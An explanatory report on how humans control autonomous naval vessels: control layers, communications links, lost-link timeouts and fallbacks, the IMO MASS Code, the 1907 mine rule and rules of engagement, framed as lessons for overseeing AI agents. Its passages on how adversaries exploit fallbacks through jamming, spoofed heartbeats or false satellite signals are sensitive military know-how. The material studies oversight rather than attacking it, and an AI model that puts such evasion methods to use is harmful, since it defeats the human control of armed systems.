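# Human control of autonomous naval vessels and its lessons for overseeing AI agents

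## What is an autonomous naval vessel, and who controls it?

An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat or ship that operates on the surface of the sea with no crew aboard. A person may steer it remotely, its own software may steer it, or the two may share the steering. Navies use USVs to patrol, to hunt mines, to carry sensors and weapons, and to blow up enemy ships by running into them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, USVs can cost less than crewed ships because designers can leave out space and equipment for a crew. They also suit voyages that would exhaust a crew, or get it killed or captured.

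Whether a ship is autonomous depends on what its technology can do, not on whether people are aboard. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted the MASS Code, its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) treats a ship as autonomous if its technology is designed and verified to control actions without human intervention. The Code covers such ships even when they have crew aboard, as the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* explains. A crewed freighter can therefore be autonomous, while an unmanned speedboat that someone drives remotely with a joystick is not. The Code is voluntary and applies to cargo ships, not warships, but several of its definitions are useful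 for warships too.

Navies have had to decide how much a machine may do by itself when its operators cannot always reach it. Developers of AI agents face a related problem. An AI agent is a general AI model that takes actions over many steps, usually through software tools, toward a goal someone has set. Whether naval practice can help these developers depends a good deal on exactly how control works at sea.

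### Kinds of vessel

The simplest USV is the explosive one-way boat. Ukraine's Magura V5 is roughly five and a half metres long and carries a warhead, and an operator steers it into the side of a ship. *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) reports that Ukraine's explosive boats have significantly damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet and that Iran has attacked oil tankers with sea drones.

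Small multi-purpose boats can be just as short. The American GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), built by the Maryland firm BlackSea, is about five metres long. US forces have used it for patrols, but Jeans notes that it can also make a one-way attack. An observer can therefore learn little from the hull about how dangerous a boat is or how closely anyone is controlling it.

Patrol and mine-hunting craft are usually larger, at 10 to 20 metres long. Singapore's navy patrols with USVs about 17 metres long. Britain's Ariadne, a boat of about 12 metres from the defence firm Thales, tows a sonar through water that may contain mines while its operators stay outside the danger area.

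The largest autonomous vessels are the size of patrol craft and sail from a pier rather than from a warship's deck. The US Navy wants them to carry extra missiles and sensors for its crewed ships, which would spread its weapons over more hulls. Seahawk, a three-hulled prototype built by the US firm Leidos, displaces 145 long tons fully loaded. Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) reports that its designers meant it to run for months without a crew or routine maintenance, and that it left with an aircraft carrier's escort group that autumn.

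### From commander to rudder

Control of a USV starts with an order, for instance to patrol a stretch of water until Thursday, report what is there and keep out of a neighbouring country's territorial sea. Staff turn the order into a mission plan with boundaries, a route, reporting times and permissions. This is the only stage at which a person can approve or refuse the whole plan before the vessel moves.

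The plan has to fit the vessel's operational envelope, the conditions and limits within which the vessel is approved to act by itself. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), which contains the text of the MASS Code, sets out what belongs in a civil ship's envelope. The envelope includes the area of operation (with its traffic and communications coverage), the limits of weather and sea, and the division of tasks between people and systems. Each function also has its own narrower set of conditions. If a camera fails in fog, one function may be outside its conditions while the ship is still within its envelope. If the ship leaves its envelope, it switches to a fallback state, a behaviour its designers chose beforehand.

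The plan then goes to a control station, which may be ashore or afloat. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) define a remote operations centre, in civil use, as a fixed or mobile site on land, or a crewed vessel, from which people operate an uncrewed vessel. When the fighting is hardest, the US Navy expects to rely on crewed ships, which "will assure command and control" of unmanned systems, according to *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, Gassler and Trinque's (2026) testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The operators need not all be sailors. Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 1, which the Navy formed for the purpose, was among the operators of Seahawk in August 2025, according to Harper (2026) in *Navy prepares to add new sea drones and vendors to online marketplace*. But Gassler and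 Trinque also said that the Navy was exploring contracts under which companies would operate the vessels.

Operators at the station can watch the vessel's position, camera pictures and engine readings. They can move a waypoint (a position on the route), take over the steering, or order the vessel to stop. Every human control except approval before departure depends on the link, the radio or satellite connection that carries readings to the station and commands to the vessel.

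On board, software turns the plan into movement. Phillips and Hanger (2012), in *Command and control of autonomous surface vehicle*, a US Navy patent, describe one way to do this. The patent is a design and not an account of a boat in service, but it lays out the steps unusually clearly. Each layer of software receives goals and limits from the one above and works on a shorter time scale:

| Layer | What it produces | Time scale |
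|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | Type of mission, constraints, acceptable risk | Hundreds of minutes |
| Mission design | Path limits and intermediate goals | Tens of minutes |
| Route planning | Navigation parameters for the next stretch | Minutes |
| Navigation | Heading commands that also avoid collisions | Tens of seconds |
| Control | Steering and throttle commands | Milliseconds to seconds |

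For a patrol, the top layer would set the boundaries of the area, the spacing of the sweeps, the finishing time, the points at which the boat reports, and the acceptable level of risk. The lower layers use that risk level when they weigh danger against the chance of completing the mission, so a commander who approves a high level also influences later manoeuvres that nobody will review. The bottom layer converts a desired heading into a rudder angle and a throttle setting, which an ordinary commercial autopilot can do.

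A separate safety block sits outside these layers. It recalculates about as often as the control layer and checks for threats to the vessel's survival, to friendly ships and to non-combatants. If it finds one, it can interrupt any layer and steer the vessel to remove the danger instead of completing the mission. Once the danger has passed, the top layer restarts the plan from the boat's current position. The safety block is a stop function that works without a link, but it covers only the dangers that its designers thought to include and its sensors can detect.

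A person can in principle take over at any of these layers, and the choice determines how good the communications link has to be. A minute's loss of contact is tolerable for someone setting waypoints, but not for someone working the rudder in a rough sea.

### How much a person does

Under remote control, a person steers the vessel continuously over the link. In their 2009 patent application, Phillips and Hanger considered this necessary for docking, meeting a large wave at an angle that would not roll the boat over, and intercepting a boat that might be hostile. Simple autopilots could already follow waypoints across empty water, but a human had to watch for traffic.

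Under supervised autonomy, software steers while a person watches and can intervene. The amount of watching varies. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a backup operator, who weighs the incoming information and decides whether to take over, from a passive operator, who stays on standby until the system signals that it needs help. The passive arrangement requires less attention, but it works only if the software detects when it needs help.

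In a pre-authorised mission, people approve the task and its limits before the vessel departs. The vessel then carries out the task without further approval, though people may still receive reports.

Military writers more often talk about "the loop". With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can approve or stop the action. Keeping a human on the loop depends on communications. In a lost link, the vessel and its operators can no longer exchange messages. A system that needs approval cannot get it and should hold back. A system that acts unless stopped carries on, and the person who was on the loop is now out of it, even though nobody decided to remove them.

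The labels also apply to individual functions, not whole vessels. A patrol boat might choose its own course through traffic while a gunner ashore uses a camera to aim and fire its machine gun. That boat is autonomous in its steering and remotely controlled in its weapons. Calling it "an autonomous armed vessel" is accurate in a sense but would mislead most people about who fires the gun. The IMO's older scale, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, can mislead in the same way because it gives each ship one of four degrees: automated support for a crew, remote control with seafarers aboard, remote control without them, and full autonomy. It was written for merchant ships, so it did not need to account for weapons. How autonomously a naval vessel steers does not determine who holds engagement authority, the power to order a weapon to be used against a particular target.

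### Avoiding other ships

The 1972 collision regulations (COLREGs), the international rules for how vessels avoid one another, apply to warships as well as merchant ships, whether a person or a computer is steering. Suppose a USV is heading north under engine power and a freighter is approaching from the east, heading west. If the freighter's compass bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two are on course to collide. Because the freighter is on the USV's starboard (right-hand) side, the USV must give way and should avoid crossing ahead of it. Normally the USV would make an early and obvious turn to starboard and pass behind the freighter, which holds its course and speed so that its movements stay predictable. If the freighter came from the west instead, it would have to give way and the USV would hold its course and speed, but the USV would also have to act once the freighter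 alone could no longer prevent a collision.

The geometry is easy to program. Recognising what is nearby is harder, because a vessel under engine power must generally keep clear of sailing boats and of fishing boats at work, and because the rules require a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". The rules also require a vessel to depart from them when that is the only way to avoid immediate danger, which is awkward to specify in code. Under the MASS Code, IMO gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones.

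### The links, and why they fail

Line-of-sight radio is the simplest link, direct and quick, but the curve of the Earth limits its range. For antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in metres, the radio horizon is about 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres. A boat with its antenna two metres above the water can reach a ship about 28 kilometres away if the ship's antenna is at 30 metres. Beyond that, operators need a satellite or a relay such as an aircraft. Satellites reach almost anywhere, but they often belong to someone other than the vessel's operator. Small US boats, for example, have relied on Starlink, SpaceX's commercial network.

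An enemy can jam either kind of link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming satellite navigation leaves the link intact but stops the vessel from getting its position by satellite. Leidos has demonstrated Seahawk following waypoints without GPS, according to Naval Today.

Links also fail without enemy action. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on internal Navy documents, describes tests off California in April 2025 in which several boats and flying drones needed more data than Starlink could reliably carry. The Navy's safety report also faulted a radio and a network system from two other suppliers. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen USVs adrift for almost an hour. A backup link helps in such an outage only if it doesn't rely on the same network. Leidos has given Seahawk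 alternatives to its main link. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a network available everywhere outweighed the vulnerability.

Sometimes a navy cuts the link itself. Radio transmissions can reveal a ship's position, so crews at war may switch off their transmitters. A USV that streams video home is easy to find, and the ship that answers it may be too. At the USV, the loss of signal looks much the same whether the cause is a jammer, a broken satellite service or a decision by its own commander.

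### Where fleets stand in late 2026

The United States has repeatedly changed its plans. Its early large USVs were experiments: Sea Hunter, Seahawk and four ships from a Pentagon project called Overlord, which cost about $370 million over three years. Until 2025 the Navy planned to buy a large type and a medium type, and Congress questioned whether the engines could survive an ocean crossing and whether the autonomy was mature. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy merged the two programmes in 2025 into the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which was to carry weapons or sensors in containers.

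By April 2026 the Navy had cancelled that programme's competition, Gassler and Trinque told the Senate, because it judged that industry was ready to sell working vessels without more government-funded prototypes. Companies would instead test their own designs at sea, and those that succeeded would be eligible for production orders. On 29 May the U.S. Navy (2026) named seven entrants for trials beginning in June, with $15 million for each company whose vessel passed.

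In September the Navy ordered 30 medium USVs at an average of $40 million each, ten apiece from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies. Harper (2026), in *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of*, reports that the first should arrive before the end of fiscal 2027 (30 September 2027). Leidos, PacMar Technologies and Sea Machines received the $15 million but no production order. The Navy said the trials had assessed how well the vessels perceived their surroundings, navigated under the collision regulations and handled a long mission. It did not mention behaviour after a lost link, but its list of capabilities was not complete (Naval Today, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*, 2026). The Navy had already opened a second round on 23 September to bring in more designs.

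Ukraine has far more experience using USVs in combat. It began with one-way attacks in 2022 and later fitted some boats with missiles. At the end of 2024, its military intelligence service reported shooting down a Russian helicopter from one of these boats.

China has displayed larger craft, including an armed USV about 58 metres long that its state shipbuilder showed at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. USVs also appeared in the Beijing military parade in September 2025. Much less is publicly known about how Chinese crews would control them.

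Britain has concentrated on mine hunting, though its 2025 defence review called for a "hybrid" navy that mixes crewed and uncrewed vessels more widely. Singapore began operating its patrol USVs in early 2025 in the Singapore Strait, which has some of the densest merchant traffic in the world.

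## What does a vessel do when it loses contact with its operators?

A vessel's software can detect a broken link only indirectly, when an expected message fails to arrive. The control station therefore sends a heartbeat, a short message at a fixed interval, even when no one has an order to give. Saglam, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Communications Equipment Performance for Reliable USV Teleoperation and Autonomy*, describe the result as a "virtual tether" between a boat and its operators.

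Each heartbeat that arrives resets a timer on board. If the timer reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the software treats the link as lost and switches the vessel to its fallback state. The station also needs a timer, reset by the vessel's replies, because a radio link can fail in one direction, leaving the vessel able to receive orders but unable to reply.

In the fallback state, the vessel keeps trying to reconnect, first on the same channel and then on any other radio or satellite service it can use. If many vessels lose the same service at once, each should wait a random interval between attempts, or they may overload the service just as it recovers.

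When messages resume, the software must check that they are genuine before it returns control to a person. An enemy who can imitate the heartbeat can keep the timer from running out, and one who can imitate commands can steer the boat. For merchant ships, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) calls for authenticated data sources, control from only one location at a time, displays on the ship and at the remote centre that show which location has control, and transfers that leave no gap in control.

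When the link returns, the operator needs time to work out what is going on. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that people need more than 20 seconds to take over even in simplified scenarios. Surveys about conventional merchant ships suggest that it takes minutes. If a boat left its fallback state as soon as the link returned, nobody would be effectively steering it during that time. It is safer for the boat to stay in fallback until an operator explicitly takes over.

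### How long should the timer run?

A longer timeout makes it less likely that a few lost messages will trigger the fallback unnecessarily, but it also lets a vessel that really is cut off continue for longer before the fallback starts.

Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and each has a 10% chance of going missing, independently of the others. If the software declares a lost link after *N* misses in a row, the expected number of false alarms per hour is 3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1^*N*. (The 0.9 is the chance that the heartbeat just before the run arrived, which ensures that a long run counts as one alarm.) A threshold of three misses gives about three false alarms an hour, while a threshold of ten gives one in roughly 350 years.

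The longer a boat waits, the farther it travels on the last command it received. At 35 knots it covers 18 metres a second, so it runs about 54 metres before the third miss and 180 metres before the tenth. If the last command was a turn toward a pier, the boat may hit the pier before the tenth miss.

This estimate is too optimistic because real losses tend to come in bursts. A passing ship may block the signal for several seconds, the boat may drop behind a swell, or someone may switch on a jammer. If the average loss is still 10%, but each missed heartbeat has an 80% chance of being followed by another, bursts begin 72 times an hour and last five seconds on average. The share of bursts that reach at least *N* misses is 0.8^(*N*−1).

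| Misses before alarm | Distance at 35 knots | Alarms, random losses | Alarms, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 m | 3 an hour | 46 an hour |
| 5 | 90 m | 1 in 31 hours | 29 an hour |
| 10 | 180 m | 1 in 350 years | 10 an hour |
| 20 | 360 m | practically never | 1 an hour |
| 30 | 540 m | practically never | 1 in 9 hours |

Each extra second of waiting removes 90% of the remaining false alarms when losses are random, but only 20% when they come in bursts like these. Bursts also make it less clear what counts as a false alarm, since contact really was lost for ten seconds. Whether the boat should have reacted depends on the downsides of reacting.

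Designers mostly set timeouts by rule of thumb, according to Saglam and colleagues, who collected measurements to improve on that. Using radios common on military drones, they ran 168 tests between a shore in Virginia and a vessel, at 14 distances out to seven miles. At data rates typical of heartbeats and commands, the radios lost about 0.002% of messages at every distance. Saglam and colleagues conclude that control software can safely use short timeouts even at long range.

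That is far better than the 10% assumed above, but the conditions were gentle. The wind stayed below five knots, the vessel did not move during a test, and most runs lasted only 20 seconds, too short to learn much about rare blackouts. Two of their observations look a lot like bursts. When a large cargo ship briefly blocked the line of sight at seven miles, losses on a heavier data stream rose to nearly 5%. At the same distance, when they tried to send as much data as possible, the connection sometimes hung for over a minute or dropped altogether. They plan further tests with moving boats, interference and obstructions, which would be more useful for choosing a timeout in practice.

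Their data also point to a failure that a heartbeat would miss. Between the shortest range and the longest, the link's capacity fell from about 45 megabits a second to about 2, while small messages still got through. A heartbeat could still arrive while the video froze, so an operator steering by camera would lose control of the boat without the timer running out. On Ukraine's sea drones, the same satellite antennas help operators guide the boat and view the video they use to classify targets, according to RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). For merchant ships, IMO wants operators to measure the link's performance against stated requirements and to have a response ready for a degraded link as well as a dead one. When capacity falls, the link should carry the most important data first.

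### Choosing a fallback

A fallback has to be safe wherever the link fails. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) examines the equivalent problem for cars. An automated car reaches a construction site that its software cannot handle, so a remote driver takes over, but the connection degrades halfway through. The driver can no longer steer properly, and the software is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can be relied on to bring the car to a safe stop. Braking in a straight line may not help. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated this on a city street with another car behind, and judged it unsafe.

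Brettin and colleagues argue that where people may drive a vehicle remotely should depend on the vehicle's ability to reach a low-risk state by itself, rather than on network quality, because nobody can guarantee a good enough connection. The same reasoning seems to apply to boats. A boat whose only fallback is to stop should not operate in a shipping lane, even if the signal there is good.

Stopping and drifting is the simplest option. It needs no position fix, no cameras and very little software, and it is usually safe in open, empty water. But a drifting boat cannot get out of anyone's way, and a one-knot current carries it nearly two kilometres in an hour, perhaps onto rocks or into another country's waters. Stopping is also the fallback an enemy would most want, because they can use a jammer to choose roughly where the boat stops, then tow it home and take it apart.

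Holding position prevents drift, provided the boat has fuel, a working engine and a reliable position fix. It suits quiet water where operators expect to regain the link soon. But an enemy who jams the link may well jam satellite navigation too. The boat must then use inertial navigation, which works out its position by adding up measured movements since the last good fix. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (Arnaoot, 2025) cites errors that grow by 0.1 to 1 nautical mile an hour, so after ten hours the boat could be one to ten nautical miles from where it is supposed to be. Staying in one area also makes it an easy target for as long as the jamming lasts.

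Staying put can be wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as a burning ship nearby. Christensen and colleagues tried handling such cases with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. The model uses a camera image to choose between holding position and making one cautious manoeuvre from a set that other software has already checked for clear water. On 40 harbour scenes, its choices matched human judgement better than simple geometric rules did, and it kept the vessel farther from fires. The researchers also tested the full sequence on the water, from the alert to a person taking over with a joystick. They designed the system for the interval before an operator steps in, not for a long loss of contact. A vessel with no link would have to run the model on board.

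Returning makes most sense when distance or an obstacle broke the link, because retracing the route should restore it. But the way back has to be clear, and water that was empty in the morning may be busy by the afternoon. A boat full of explosives may also be too dangerous to let back into its home harbour. An enemy can exploit this fallback by placing one jammer at the mouth of a strait, which turns back every boat each time it approaches. The enemy can also follow a returning boat to its base or mother ship.

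False satellite signals shift the position that the boat calculates and could send it to the wrong place. Arnaoot mentions a team from Texas that diverted an $80 million yacht in the Mediterranean this way. As a defence, he suggests comparing the satellite position with the inertial one and, if they disagree, keeping whichever better fits the ship's last known position, speed and heading.

Continuing with the plan takes away much of what an enemy gains by jamming, since the boat neither stops nor turns back. It also requires the most capable software, which must recognise and avoid other vessels without help. The plan can become outdated, because nobody can tell the boat if a ceasefire begins or a friendly ship moves into the area after contact fails. An enemy could also jam the link to block a recall order, hoping that the boat will blunder into a neutral country's waters. The boat can keep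 sailing without being able to fire if its weapons require a person's approval for each shot, since that approval cannot reach it without a link.

The most drastic choice is for the boat to disable or destroy itself. This keeps its equipment and codes out of enemy hands, and it can make sense for an explosive boat that would drift about with a live warhead. But it is safe only if nobody is close by, which the operators can no longer check. An enemy could also sink a whole group of boats with a cheap jammer. Milder versions, such as erasing the codes or making the warhead safe, leave the hull open to capture but do less harm if the alarm is false.

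A vessel can use several of these responses in sequence. It could slow down after three missed heartbeats, hold position after thirty, and head for a meeting point after an hour, leaving anything irreversible until last. This eases the timeout problem considerably, because slowing down 46 times an hour is only a nuisance, while even one mistaken self-destruction loses the boat. In the IMO's code, the record that goes with a ship's safety certificate has space for several fallback states and the order in which they activate.

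These fallbacks assume that the computer running them still works. Arnaoot proposes adding a second, simpler computer to monitor the main one. If the main computer stopped sending data at the required rate, or its orders looked dangerous, the backup would cut the main computer's power, steer for the nearest safe point and notify the station. The backup would accept new software only through a physical port, so an intruder on the link could not alter it. This is an untested proposal, but it covers a failure that a heartbeat signal from shore cannot reveal.

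### Continuing the mission in silence

In its July 2025 solicitation for the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, the US Navy asked for a vessel able to "safely continue the mission if communications with the control station are lost". The Navy's budget documents help explain why, since they describe deployments lasting weeks and voyages across oceans. The Navy's first-choice design was to cover at least 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours. A ship that stopped whenever its link failed might take much longer to make such a voyage.

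The Navy listed this ability in its solicitation as "highly desired" but did not require it for entry. It did not define "safely", limit how long a vessel could continue alone, or distinguish a vessel carrying sensors from one carrying missiles. The Navy had cancelled the competition by April 2026, so the solicitation shows what the Navy wanted but not what any vessel can do.

In the same passage, the Navy asked for vessels that avoid collisions in poor visibility and when they are not allowed to transmit. Radar sends out radio pulses, so a vessel under radio silence loses its radar as well as its link. It still has cameras, perhaps microphones, and perhaps lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Arnaoot notes that heavy rain, fog and snow can scatter lidar's beams, so on a foggy night under radio silence, a vessel might detect very little around it. The Navy did not specify whether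 a vessel had to cope with both conditions at once.

A vessel cannot treat a silence its commander has ordered as a fault. If the loss-of-contact timer kept running, the order would trigger the fallback, and within seconds every boat in the group would stop, circle or head home, just when the commander most wanted them to go on unnoticed. The normal response to a fault, calling repeatedly to reconnect, would also break the silence.

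The mission plan therefore needs to schedule the silence, with a start, an end and times at which the boat listens for orders. During the silence, the software ignores missing heartbeats and declares a lost link only if the station fails to call at an agreed time. A station safely ashore can keep sending heartbeats while the boat listens without transmitting, but a controlling ship that is also trying to hide cannot. In its solicitation, the Navy takes a step toward this approach by asking for vessels that automatically adjust their radio emissions to suit the mission requirements they receive from the control station.

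During a planned silence, operators cannot tell from missing messages that they have lost contact with the vessel. If an enemy starts jamming an hour into an eight-hour silence, nobody may notice for seven hours, and a recall order sent in that time will not arrive. Choosing the length of a silence is the same problem as choosing a timeout, but over hours.

### The Starlink disruptions of 2025

In August 2025, within weeks of that solicitation, the Navy was testing unmanned boats off California when a worldwide Starlink outage affected millions of users. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Marine Link, the outage left two dozen of the boats "bobbing" offshore and halted operations for almost an hour.

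The Navy had already concluded in its safety report on the April tests that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In the weeks before the August outage, intermittent connection problems disrupted another series of tests, and the causes were not immediately clear.

Network overload and outages can both cut off many boats at once. On an overloaded network that is still running, heartbeats can get stuck behind video, so that several boats time out together. In an outage, every boat on the service loses contact at the same moment. If 24 boats share one service that is down 1% of the time, they all lose contact 1% of the time, whereas with fully independent links, each down 1% of the time, they would practically never all lose contact together. A fallback that is harmless for one boat can be dangerous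 when 24 follow it at once, for instance if they all head for the same meeting point.

The reporting does not make clear what the Navy had programmed the boats to do if they lost contact. Boats designed to stop and drift would be expected to bob, but boats holding position might look much the same from a distance. The boats might also have had no real fallback and coasted to a halt when the steering commands stopped, or they might already have been idling between tests. Reuters does not describe a timeout, an attempt to switch to another radio, or how far the boats moved. It mentions no collisions or injuries.

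Jalopnik's *Global Starlink Outage Tanked U.S. Navy Drone Boat Test* (2026) reports that the Navy "lost control" of 24 vessels, a stronger claim than Reuters' report of disrupted communications and a halted test. If a boat stops because it was designed to stop when the link fails, it is out of contact but still doing what its designers intended. Still, the test did not continue without a link, and the Navy had just asked for larger vessels that could operate without one. The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters. The Pentagon's chief information officer said that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems", which does not explain why the test stopped.

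### A rule from 1907

Governments faced a similar problem with naval mines more than a century ago. Both sides used mines heavily in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and endangered merchant ships. Governments then agreed on Hague Convention VIII, which entered into force on 26 January 1910 (National Security Archive, *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, 1907).

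Article 1 bans unanchored contact mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so once they have missed. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers loose mines the worst kind because they drift with currents and weather, usually beyond the control of whoever laid them, and are the most likely to hit the wrong ship, including one of the layer's own.

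Two features of the rule suit unmanned vessels. The time limit runs from when control ends, not from when the weapon enters the water. The weapon must also be built to make itself harmless, so the safeguard does not depend on a signal getting through.

The convention's wording does not cover boats that steer themselves. An explosive boat that loses its link and stops with a live warhead is a lot like a drifting mine, while one that runs past its target is more like a torpedo that has missed. But in an hour, a boat at 35 knots could travel 65 kilometres, whereas a loose mine in a one-knot current would drift less than two.

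A patrol boat that loses contact could lock its gun and keep patrolling, which would satisfy both the Navy's wish to continue the mission and the idea behind the 1907 rule. An explosive one-way boat cannot disable its weapon and continue its mission, because its mission is to explode.

The convention is legally weak. Under Article 7, it applies only if every country fighting in the war is a party to it. The journal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which a passing ship can set off without touching them. The article nevertheless finds that the convention has shaped customary law on mines, which binds states because they generally follow its rules and regard them as binding.

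### The code for merchant ships

The MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May, took effect on 1 July 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the code's minimum ship size as 500 gross tonnage. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in 2032.

The Code distinguishes between degraded and unsafe states. A ship that has lost one function but is still within its operational envelope is in a degraded state and may continue. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an unsafe state.

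Designers have to assess the risks of each fallback and be able to test it. A fallback should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and the ship should be able to notify its operators when it enters one. If the risk assessment requires it, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time. If the fallback also fails, a contingency plan takes effect.

The IMO asks a merchant ship that loses contact with its operators to enter a fallback state only "when necessary", so a designer could seek approval for an operating envelope in which the ship crosses part of an ocean without contact. But if contact fails after a security incident, IMO guidance is that the ship should enter a fallback state and be able to remain in it until secure communications return.

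This guidance is sensible for a freighter but would be awkward for a warship. In wartime, a lost link may well be caused by an enemy attack, so a navy that followed the guidance would let the enemy take its ships off their missions by jamming them. This is probably the best argument for the Navy's preference for continuing, but it holds only if the vessel can continue safely, and there is little public evidence that it can.

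The Code also requires an override that lets people take over from the software. It should be simple, immediate and independent of the systems it controls. A human master remains responsible for the ship and should be able to intervene when necessary. If nobody is aboard, the override depends on the communications link. Once the link fails, only the fallback protects the ship, and how well it works depends on decisions people made beforehand. The master must also approve any change to the voyage plan, so a ship that is meant to return after losing contact needs that approval before it sails.

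The IMO also wants ships to keep records for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct the automated systems' decisions. Such records could show whether the boats off California stopped by design.

None of this binds navies, because the Code excludes warships and naval auxiliaries. Most of the small boats in the 2025 tests would also have been far below its size threshold, although IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships where practicable. A navy can use the Code's tests for a good fallback, but it does not have to do so or tell anyone what its vessels will do when the link fails.

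## Who decides when an unmanned vessel may use force?

Before a navy arms a USV, it has to decide who holds engagement authority over the weapons and what happens to that authority when the link fails. The detailed orders are usually secret, but the concepts behind them are public, as is much of the policy on weapons that select their own targets.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that specify when, against what and on whose authority military units may use force. The law sets the outer limit, but ROE are often much stricter for political reasons. For example, a government might forbid its ships to fire on vessels they could lawfully attack, to keep a dispute from escalating.

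Permission to use force starts with political leaders and passes through senior commanders to the captain of each ship. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them. A captain who needs wider permission, say to fire warning shots at any boat that comes within a mile, has to ask for it. Commanders can also keep some decisions for themselves, such as when to fire long-range missiles, while letting captains use their guns freely.

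Self-defence is different because a commander needs no permission from a superior. Under the US standing rules of engagement, whose unclassified part dates from 2005, commanders always have the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, so a commander may fire before the other side does, and "imminent" need not mean immediate.

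In a war, a higher authority can declare the enemy's forces hostile. Captains may then attack them without waiting for them to do anything threatening. The decision to attack then depends largely on positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the target is a legitimate military one.

Proportionality has two meanings here. In self-defence, a commander should use no more force than it takes to end the threat. When attacking during an armed conflict, a commander must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

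All these rules are written for people. A USV's software cannot claim a right of self-defence, so someone elsewhere has to either decide to use force in the vessel's defence or decide beforehand when the software may fire.

### A fast boat approaches

Suppose a USV carrying missiles is patrolling a busy strait during a period of peacetime tension. Its radar picks up a boat four nautical miles away, coming straight at it at 40 knots. If the USV stays where it is, the boat will reach it in six minutes.

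Software can measure the boat's position, speed and distance, and calculate how close it will pass. Even these figures are unreliable at long range. At four nautical miles, a two-degree error in the boat's heading can make a collision course look like a miss by about 260 metres, or the reverse. At one nautical mile, the same error changes the result by only 65 metres, but the boat is then 90 seconds away.

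Identification is harder. Software can compare a camera image or radar echo with a library of known vessels and may recognise the type of hull. But smugglers, coastguards and navies can all use similar boats.

No sensor measures intent. To judge it, a captain would call an approaching boat on the radio, sound a siren, turn away to see whether it follows, and look for people uncovering a gun. The captain would also know whether intelligence staff had warned of an attack that morning, or whether there was a speedboat race nearby. A designer can turn some of this into a rule, such as treating a boat as hostile if it ignores two warnings, follows the vessel through two turns and comes within 1,000 metres. But the software would then be testing for behaviour that often goes with hostile intent, and a curious or foolish person might behave the same way.

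How well such a rule works depends on where and when the navy uses it. Suppose it flags 99% of attackers and 2% of harmless boats. If one fast approach in a thousand is an attack, the rule flags about 20 harmless boats for every attacker, so about 95% of the boats it fired on would be harmless. In a war, in waters that civilians have left, perhaps half of all approaches are attacks, and 98% of the boats flagged by the same sensors and software would be attackers. Someone still has to judge how likely an attack is, and that judgment depends mostly on information from outside the vessel.

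Proportionality also requires judgment. Software could estimate how many people are in the boat, but someone has to decide how much risk to their lives is acceptable to protect an empty ship. A USV's commander has no crew aboard to protect, only hardware and whoever might be harmed if someone captured the missiles. That seems to me a reason to wait longer before firing, or to try harder to get away, though attackers may be bolder against a vessel with nobody aboard.

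| Question about the boat | Can software answer it? |
|---|---|
| Where is it, and how close will it pass? | Yes, with errors that shrink as it approaches |
| Has it crossed a set boundary? | Yes, if the USV knows its own position |
| What kind of vessel is it? | Partly, but similar hulls have different users |
| Has it committed a hostile act? | Often, if the sensors can detect gunfire or a launch |
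| Does it intend to attack? | Only by testing for behaviour that someone chose in advance |
| Would firing be proportionate? | No, though software can supply some of the estimates |

### When the person decides

The strictest arrangement is for a person to approve each shot. The US Navy tried this in its Digital Talon exercise off the Arabian Peninsula on 23 October 2023. NAVCENT's *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* (2023) describes how crewed ships and unmanned craft worked together to find a simulated enemy boat. A Devil Ray, a fast USV made by MARTAC, then launched small guided munitions and hit the target directly each time. A person in an operations centre ashore made the engagement decisions.

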